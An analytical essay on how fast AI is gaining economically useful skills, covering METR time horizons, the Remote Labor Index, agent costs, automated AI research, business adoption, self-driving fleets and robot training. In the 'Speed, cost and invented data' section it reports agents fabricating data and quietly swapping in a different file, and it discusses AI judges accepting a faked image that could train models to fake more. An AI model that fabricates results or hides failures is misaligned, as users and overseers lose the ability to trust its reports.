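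An employer would usually want an AI to succeed more than half the time. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that by Ord's analysis of METR's data, the 80% horizon is roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon. The formula gives a quarter when b is 1, so Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of about three hours. This estimate is sensitive to the shape of the curve. If b were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be a tenth of the 50% horizon, or a little over an hour.

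The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but later estimates are closer to four months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, its horizon depends on a few very long ones, and a few lucky attempts can change it by many hours. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a sign that its horizon is longer than METR can reliably measure.

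METR's tasks measure what a model can do with its existing training and the instructions for each task. The model starts each task afresh, so a 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that it could learn a job in 12 hours. A clerk in her third month at the insurer has learned which garages inflate their bills and which manager wants to hear about large claims early. None of this was in her instructions, and she will still be using it on claims next year.

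Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about tests of other digital work. They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but say the tasks are so well-defined and self-contained that high scores wouldn't imply end-to-end automation of a profession. One of these tests, OpenAI's GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals rated the best 2025 model's work as good as an expert's, or better, on just under half of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even very careful tests of this kind, such as GDPval, are a poor guide to when AI could do a given job.

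### Whole projects for paying clients

The tasks in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are closer to real work because they are whole projects of the kind clients pay freelancers for. The researchers bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240 projects. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

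An AI system gets the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work. Three people compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

| Date | Best system | Projects completed to a professional standard |
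|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 10, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Fable 5.2's November score of 41%, reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects. The best system a year earlier had completed six. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the test with Scale AI, now calculates that the score doubles every three months. The figures fit that, but the latest doubling depends entirely on Fable 5.2, since Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. The score can also double only once more before reaching the 100% limit.

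Some of the improvement comes from better conditions. The first systems could spend up to $30 per project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each system had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second AI agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The model still matters a great deal, since GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% under the new conditions.

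Even Fable 5's better work had obvious faults. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those made by earlier AI models, but its prongs were crude and rounded. For another project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was a misshapen block.

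The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the humans. The AI judge had matched the human average on older models, so the problem appeared only when the work got better. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to catch the fake bathroom, and current models are bad at using such software. This could slow down training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning with a judge that accepts fake pictures would teach a model to make more of them.

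The projects also undermine time horizons as a general measure of ability. METR's curve relies on success falling as tasks take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with task length. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. So the 12-hour horizon applies to tasks like programming and can't simply be extended to other office work.

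Mazeika and colleagues left out any work that requires talking to the client, physical work, work whose results take months to show, and kinds of programming that judges couldn't easily inspect. These exclusions make the projects easier to score, but they also remove much of what makes a job hard to learn from a brief. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work.

### Speed, cost and invented data

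Low success rates might be acceptable if attempts were cheap enough. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded 48 freelancers and four AI agent setups doing the same 16 tasks, such as checking attendance records, predicting stock prices and designing a logo. They saved every click and keystroke with screenshots, and used a language model to group these into comparable steps. They estimate that the skills these tasks require cover 71.9% of daily activities in 287 US occupations that use computers.

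The agents took 88.3% less time than people and cost 90.4–96.2% less. The agents wrote a program for almost every step, even in design, where people mostly worked by eye.

The AI systems' work was worse, though, and they sometimes hid the problem. Some invented data to produce a plausible result. Some, when they couldn't read a file the user had supplied, found and used a different one. An insurer would have to check the figures in every report to find out which were real.

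The freelancers were allowed to use AI. Those who used it to help with their usual steps worked 24.3% faster, while those who handed steps over to it entirely worked 17.7% slower, mostly because they had to check and repair the results. In the earlier break-even formula, the time spent on checks and repairs is part of c, the cost of having the model do the task once. These were 2025 agents, and checking should take less time as models make fewer mistakes.

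Agents also lose their speed when they can't write a program. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,910 very small web tasks, such as filtering a table of invoices to show late payments in euros. People needed 4.8 seconds on average, and the fastest AI setup took 3.7 times as long. Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2% of the tasks in the best conditions, but on average the models failed in more than 40% of attempts with sliders and drag-and-drop lists, which people manage in a step or two. If a job includes five such steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it will get all five right only about a third of the time.

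Failed attempts were also costly on the Remote Labor Index. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each project that a client would accept would have cost about $950, well above the $633 that professionals charged on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would bring that cost down to $363. Both figures are overestimates, since the Center for AI Safety set the limit so that most projects wouldn't reach it. But neither includes the client's time reviewing failed attempts, which could easily cancel out the savings on a $200 logo.

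### Whether AI improves one skill at a time

The Remote Labor Index gives each system a single score, so it can't show whether progress is broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, experienced workers made more than 60,000 assessments of AI's work on more than 6,000 text tasks drawn from O\*NET. The researchers tested whether AI suddenly masters a few tasks at a time (a crashing wave) or gradually improves at nearly all of them (a rising tide), and found little evidence of crashing waves.

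This is some evidence against the view that machines gain skills one at a time. If each skill needed its own large supply of data, different tasks should improve at different times, unless developers bought data for thousands of tasks at about the same speed. Developers do buy data for a wide range of work, so this is possible, but skills that carry over between tasks are a simpler explanation for improvement across many tasks at once. The study covers only text tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, which leaves out many of the tasks where people who hold the narrow view expect AI to fail.

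AI's success also varies by type of work. Fortune (2026) reported that, in an earlier round of the results, success rates were lower in skilled legal and IT roles than in the text tasks of construction and maintenance workers. Welingelichte Kringen lists sound, images, report writing and looking up data as the areas where AI does best on the Remote Labor Index. The hardest projects involve many files that have to be consistent with each other, such as a model of a house that must look right from every side.

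AI models did worst in a test at a real workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index. One would expect a gap between the two results if learning a particular job is the hard part, because an outside client judges a logo on its own, whereas an employer may expect work to fit its methods and earlier publications. But Epoch AI may simply have high standards, and one workplace is a small sample.

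### AI research as the hardest case

AI research matters more than other office work because the fast scenarios depend on automating it. AI's ability to do this research is also harder to test, since nobody knows the right answer in advance.

Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads", which still means working under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and AI judges can be far too generous to AI, as with the bathroom picture. The rise is so steep that it probably reflects a real change, but the 26% figure is much less trustworthy than a count by outside researchers would be.

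OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

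In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors, serving as outside judges, rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

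Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may judge work on their own topic harshly. Still, the pattern matches Anthropic's own account that Claude carries out experiments well but is much worse at choosing what to do. It is also consistent with RE-Bench, an older comparison of people and AI agents on AI research problems with a time limit. Margondai and colleagues note that the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but people scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. Current agents can work for much longer than those did. Kirgis and colleagues' result suggests that agents now have more trouble judging which results are worth having than working for long periods.

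This is a mixed result for the plan to have automated researchers discover a better way to learn. The agents can take over the engineering, but they don't yet replace the person who judges whether the answer is good.

### Use at work

Businesses use AI much less than the tests might suggest. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the share of US firms that told a Census Bureau survey they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Individuals adopted it faster, with close to 53% of the population using generative AI within three years of its mass-market release, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

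Larger companies have gone further with AI, but with little effect on their earnings. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to review the code, decide what users need and persuade them to want the software, and faster coding doesn't speed up that work.

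In a survey by Epoch AI, workers kept about two-thirds of AI outputs with at most minor edits. They made larger edits to 27% and largely redid another 5%. Epoch AI concludes that people and AI are dividing up tasks differently, and that AI is not yet automating whole jobs.

The market for small freelance jobs has changed faster, perhaps because clients can stop hiring without firing anyone. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) describes a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025, in which new writing projects fell by 32% and new translation projects by 20%. Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, the price range of most projects in the Remote Labor Index. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, so AI may not explain the whole decline. OpenAI's *Work at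 the Frontier* (November 2026), a joint study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours in projects that involve AI, a result that suits both companies.

Low use is weak evidence that AI can't learn to do the work, because firms were also slow to adopt earlier technologies. They have to buy the software, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganize the work around it. When the user is willing, the model has full access and somebody has paid for plenty of computing, failures can't be due to slow adoption. The Remote Labor Index and Hong's test both meet these conditions. Models failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and fell short of the standard in Hong's test.

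Even then, the failure may have little to do with learning. Many early failures on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* were basic. It lists unfinished work, such as videos that stopped too soon, in 35.7% of failed projects, and damaged or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. Better tools and more careful checking could fix these problems without changing how models learn.

A direct test of learning would keep one system in one job for six months and compare its 500th claim with its first. If a new employee improved over that time and the system didn't, even with good notes, slow learning would be an obstacle to replacing her. The tests described here measure each piece of work separately, so an employer can't use them to judge whether the system would get better at the job.

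### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model of why people who use AI stay busy. A piece of work consists of E small decisions. For a fraction of them, written ν (the Greek letter nu), the AI can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to explain. People also check the results, correct errors and divide the work into parts, and each of these takes some effort per decision. Total human effort is therefore

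H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms stand for checking, correcting and dividing.

Suppose an insurer wants a website for claims that involves 1,000 decisions, and explaining each decision to the AI takes one unit of human effort. If a tenth of the decisions are new to the AI, explaining them takes 100 units. If checking takes 50 units and the remaining work takes another 50, the total is 200. A website twice as large takes 400. A better AI might halve the effort for both websites, but doubling the website's size would still double the human effort.

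By the same reasoning, the parts that need a person limit how much AI can speed up the work. If those parts take a tenth of the original working time, the whole job can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, which was originally about computers that split a calculation among many processors.

Liang admits that the formula is "essentially bookkeeping", because the assumptions already make every term grow with the size of the job. The paper's simulations follow the same assumptions, so they can't confirm the model. The model's bolder prediction is that, as AI improves, human effort will stay proportional to the size of the work until all four terms reach zero, and then stop growing with it, with no intermediate stage. Liang calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong.

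Liang's model also doesn't imply that jobs are safe. In one simulation, human effort falls from 1.05 units per decision when the AI can guess nothing about what the person wants to 0.06 when it correctly guesses 99% of it. Effort is still proportional to the size of the work, but one person can do what would otherwise take about 17.

Another weakness is that "new to the AI" can mean either that the AI lacks information about what the person wants, or that it has this information but must find a new way to do the task. Finding a new way doesn't necessarily take human effort. With Erdős problem 728, nobody told the AI systems which steps to take, but people still had to work out what the question meant, and that work fits Liang's model better.

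Liang says the model would fail if one general instruction could settle hundreds of smaller decisions, as "make it look like our old website" does, or if automatic methods such as software tests or formal proofs could do most of the checking. An AI that pursued its own goals wouldn't need instructions, but Liang leaves that case out of the model.

Liang thinks the model is most likely to be proved wrong if the AI learns during the work. The formula assumes that the AI is as likely to need help at the thousandth decision as at the first. If it learned from each explanation, so that the chance of needing help fell to 1/2 at the second decision, 1/3 at the third and so on, a person would have to explain only about 7.5 of the 1,000 decisions. Doubling the size of the website would raise that to about 8.2. The amount of checking would still grow with the size of the job, unless the AI also became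 reliable enough for the insurer to risk checking less and less of its work.

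## What AI does and fails to do in driving and robotics

Physical work allows fewer retries than designing a website, where an insurer can throw away a bad draft and ask for another. That makes physical work the hardest test of the idea that machines can succeed without learning efficiently.

The internet contains an enormous amount of writing but no comparable record of physical work. A video of a plumber tightening a joint shows where the hands went, but not how hard they pushed. Physical practice is also slow. AlphaZero played its 44 million games of chess in nine hours, while a robot that takes two minutes to fold a shirt would need 167 years to fold 44 million. A thousand robots could do it in two months, but someone would have to pay for the robots and any shirts they tore. Learning to drive by trial and error is dangerous because a mistake can kill people.

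### Hours at the wheel

According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. A 16-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has already been awake for about 93,000 hours, and has spent some of them watching traffic.

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million every quarter. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software drives customers' cars while the owner watches the road. Its total passed 18 billion miles in late November, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala.

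The table assumes average speeds of 25 miles an hour for Waymo and 30 for Tesla.

| Fleet | Miles | Hours | Ratio to 20 hours of practice | Ratio to 93,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 271 million | 10.9 million | 540,000 | About 120 |
| Tesla, supervised | 18 billion | 600 million | 30 million | About 6,400 |

The gap is far smaller if we count all 16 years of the learner's life. Patel says it is still at least three to four orders of magnitude. That estimate fits Tesla's total but is too high for Waymo's.

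These ratios don't measure how much data the cars needed, though. A few months earlier, when the totals were about 200 million and 10 billion miles, the same calculation gave about 90 and 3,600. The ratios rose because the cars kept driving, not because the software became worse at learning.

Waymo also drove all 271 million miles after its software was good enough to drive alone, so most of them can't have been necessary to reach that level. But the total leaves out test drives with a person at the wheel and the billions of simulated miles on which Waymo trains. One billion simulated miles would add 40 million hours, several times the hours in the 271 million real miles.

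Tesla's counter adds up the distances that cars report when they park. It doesn't show which recordings Tesla used for training, and the company would have little reason to use more recordings of empty highways when it already has many. About 60% of the miles were driven outside cities, and some were driven with software that Tesla has since replaced.

Companies also need to drive many miles to find out whether a car is safe. Where Waymo operates, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so a few thousand miles would show almost nothing about whether a program drives more safely.

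### Whether the car's computer is too small

The LessWrong post that criticizes both Byrnes and Bouchard puts much of the blame on the car's computer. According to the post, Tesla's widely used Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, that holds at most 32 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. The post puts the brain at about 150 trillion connections, or 4,700 times as many. Small networks need more data to reach the same level, so the companies would have to make up for the small computer with more driving data. Even then, the computer would limit how well the car could drive.

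The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much this could explain, though researchers fitted it to text and driving may be different. If the car's network is the best size for its data, an infinitely large network would need about a seventh as much data. That would leave ratios of about 16 for Waymo and 900 for Tesla. If the car's network is as undersized as the 8-billion-parameter language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, an infinitely large one could need as little as 1/166 of the data, which would bring Waymo's ratio below 1 and Tesla's down to about 40.

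But the car's computer limits only the network that runs in the car. Both companies train in data centers, where they already use large world models to simulate traffic. If a very large network could learn to drive from little experience, it could generate as many training examples as the small network needed, and the company would need few extra real miles. A small computer therefore better explains why a car might stop improving than why companies collect so much data.

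Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with a fleet's total driving, because the teenager has years of other experience. But he argues that if any known AI system could be trained on varied experience and then taught to drive in 30 hours, somebody would already have done it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He doesn't accept that the only problem is fitting such a system into a car or paying for the computing.

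The post's author replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the program that learned Atari games from two hours of play, might be enough. It would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer and about two years of varied driving, which is about 17,500 hours if nonstop, or roughly 1/620 of Waymo's total. The author gave it a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person, but conceded that a learner trained the way Byrnes describes would need some new ideas, especially for world models that carry over to new situations.

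Byrnes is right that nobody has demonstrated such a learner, but his inference from this is weaker, because carmakers had little reason to develop a driving system whose computer wouldn't fit in a car. Robots are a better test, since a robot arm bolted to a bench can use a computer of any size.

### Where cars drive themselves

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. Waymo said that by July 2026 anyone could hail its cars in more than ten cities. In August it opened its Dallas and Houston services to everyone and was preparing to remove the drivers in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It plans to expand to London and Munich.

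Waymo took eleven years from the start of the project to reach its first city, and it now adds several in a year. This is evidence against the idea that machines have to learn nearly every new situation separately. But Waymo still uses human drivers to map each new city and tests its cars there with specialists on board, while a person who moves from Phoenix to Houston can start driving the same day.

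Tesla's driverless taxi service is much smaller. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports 3.1 million driverless miles between January 22 and October 18, 2026, about two-thirds of them in Austin. The count reached 6 million on November 24, and on December 2 Tesla claimed more than 10 million.

The last increase is hard to believe because it works out to about 500,000 miles a day, or about 680 miles for each of the 739 cars that Tesla had in Texas in October. The fleet may have grown, or Tesla may have changed what it counts. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving.

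Early in 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said safe unsupervised driving would require 10 billion miles of data, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). Tesla has since collected 18 billion, but its customers still have to watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo removed its drivers after far fewer miles, but its cars use laser sensors as well as cameras and stay on roads Waymo has mapped.

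Driverless taxis also do only a tiny share of the driving. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in four areas where people drove 222 billion, or one mile for every 4,400 that people drove. No car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

### Whether driverless cars are safer

The best independent evidence on Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization. Self-driving car companies have to report crashes that ordinary drivers often wouldn't, so the official numbers for the two groups aren't directly comparable. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

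Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. Based on those crashes, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on little data.

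The method depends on the researchers' judgment, but only a large error would reverse the result. Waymo would have needed about 200 such crashes, instead of 64, to match the human crash rate. The study also found 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo calculates 82% fewer from its 271 million miles, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

Analysts point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore don't show how the cars would do on an unmapped country road.

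Tesla reports no injuries in its first 3.1 million driverless miles. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If crashes happen independently, cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance (e^−9.1) of causing none, so luck is an unlikely explanation if Tesla's estimate is right. The safety of pedestrians and cyclists is much less certain. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have hit an average of slightly more than 0.5 pedestrians or cyclists over that distance, so cars as dangerous as human drivers would still have had a nearly 60% chance of hitting none. US regulators are also looking into reports that Tesla's cars went too fast near schools.

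Miles driven under an owner's supervision can't show how safe Tesla's software would be alone, because the owner can prevent a crash by taking over. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* cites Tesla's figures of one serious collision per 6 million miles with the software on and one per 2 million in Teslas that people drive themselves with crash-avoidance features. Owners may also use the software more on easy roads, which would lower its collision rate. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* dismisses an earlier edition of Tesla's report as marketing.

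### Closed lanes and hand signals

A driverless car with an excellent crash record can still fail in situations that people handle easily. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes two recalls that appear to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars.

The first followed eleven incidents between October 1 and November 9 in which cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes. Nobody was hurt, but California's regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped all its highway trips until it could fix the problem.

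The other recall followed a crash in May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. A teenager with 20 hours of driving practice would know that the officer was still there.

People who expect AI to stay narrow would predict failures like these, because no driving dataset can include every strange situation. But Waymo fixed the hand-signal problem with a software update for its fleet, whereas every teenager has to learn hand signals separately. Engineers can work through rare situations if they are mostly variations on a few hundred themes, but if new kinds keep appearing faster than engineers can handle them, Waymo will need a system that can work out what to do by itself.

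### How engineers train robots

A taxi mostly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to pick them up. Engineers often train robots by remote control, or teleoperation:

1. A person watches through the robot's cameras and moves its arms with a pair of controllers.
2. Software records the images and the person's commands many times a second.
3. Training adjusts a neural network so that it predicts the next commands from the images, much as a language model predicts the next token.
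4. The network controls the robot without the person.

Small errors can add up once the network is in control. If the gripper is a centimeter too far left, the next image may look unlike anything in the recordings, which makes the next command more likely to be wrong. The operator can take over and demonstrate how to recover, but this requires even more of their time.

Robots can also practice in simulations, where they can fall a million times without breaking anything. Engineers vary the simulated friction, weights and lighting so that the robot doesn't depend on one exact set of conditions. This works well for walking. Towels, cables and food are harder to simulate because they bend and squash in complicated ways, and a robot trained in an inaccurate simulation may fail in a real kitchen.

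Another approach is to train one network on recordings from many types of robots. A humanoid hand and a two-fingered gripper need different commands to pick up a mug, but both have to find the handle. Waymo's move to a new car model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, is a much easier version of the same problem, but early drives in the new car still had a specialist on board.

Ordinary videos could reduce the need for remote control. In one test, Dreamer 4, the Minecraft program, received the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of its 2,500 hours of recordings. It still learned most of what it could have learned from the full set about how actions change the game. A robot might similarly learn how kitchens work from cooking videos, then need only a small number of recordings to connect this knowledge to the movements of its own arms. But videos don't record what a person feels by touch,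 such as how slippery a plate is during washing.

### The operator and the robot

Robots still succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Margondai and colleagues. A robot that got each step of a ten-step chore right 81% of the time would finish the chore about 12% of the time. To finish it 95% of the time, the robot would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

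Better hardware alone probably won't fix this. People need only hours to learn to operate an unfamiliar robot, but Patel points out that AI still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with one after millions of hours of demonstrations. If a person can clear a table with the same arm and cameras the AI uses, and the AI can't, the hardware is good enough and the problem is how the AI controls it.

The person also starts with decades of experience with cups and tables, and only has to learn how the controls move the arm. But one million hours of demonstrations is about 11 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. Those hours are probably much less varied than the teenager's, and a robot learns little about other kitchens from a thousand recordings of the same one.

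At $25 an hour, a million more hours of operators' time would cost $25 million, a small sum next to the $2 billion a year that Mercor claimed to be earning from expert data and similar work. Robots and access to thousands of homes would add to the cost, but AI companies could afford a lot more data if they expected it to be enough.

Robot arms also weaken the argument that self-driving systems need so much data because the car's computer is small. An arm in a laboratory can connect to a rack of computers with far more memory than a Tesla, yet it still needs huge numbers of demonstrations. Its network must react within a fraction of a second, which limits its size somewhat, and even the largest networks are much smaller than the brain. But if the car's small computer were the main reason for needing so much data, robots that don't have to carry their computers should need much less.

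Robots have to be cheap, durable and safe around children, so Patel goes too far when he treats inefficient learning as the reason robotics isn't already an enormous industry. Some tasks also need better hardware. An operator who can't feel resistance through the controls may not notice that a screw has gone in crooked, and a better learning method wouldn't give the robot a sense of touch.

The main obstacle therefore varies from task to task.

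| Task | Situation in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Welding the same car part on a production line | Robots have done it for decades | Reprogramming when the product changes |
| Taxi rides in mapped US cities | Waymo does it in more than ten cities | Rare situations, permits and the cost of expansion |
| Taxi rides on freeways | Waymo has stopped them for now | Reliability around closed lanes |
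| Driving a private car anywhere | Tesla's software does much of it, but the owner has to watch | Reliability |
| Varied housework | Robots fail at most tasks | Learning from limited data, then reliability |
| Work that depends on delicate touch | People do most of it | Hardware as well as learning |

Mistakes also matter more in some jobs than in others. A warehouse can use a robot that drops one parcel in a hundred, because a worker can pick the parcel up. A hospital couldn't accept that failure rate from a robot that lifts patients, and it couldn't let the robot improve by practicing on them.
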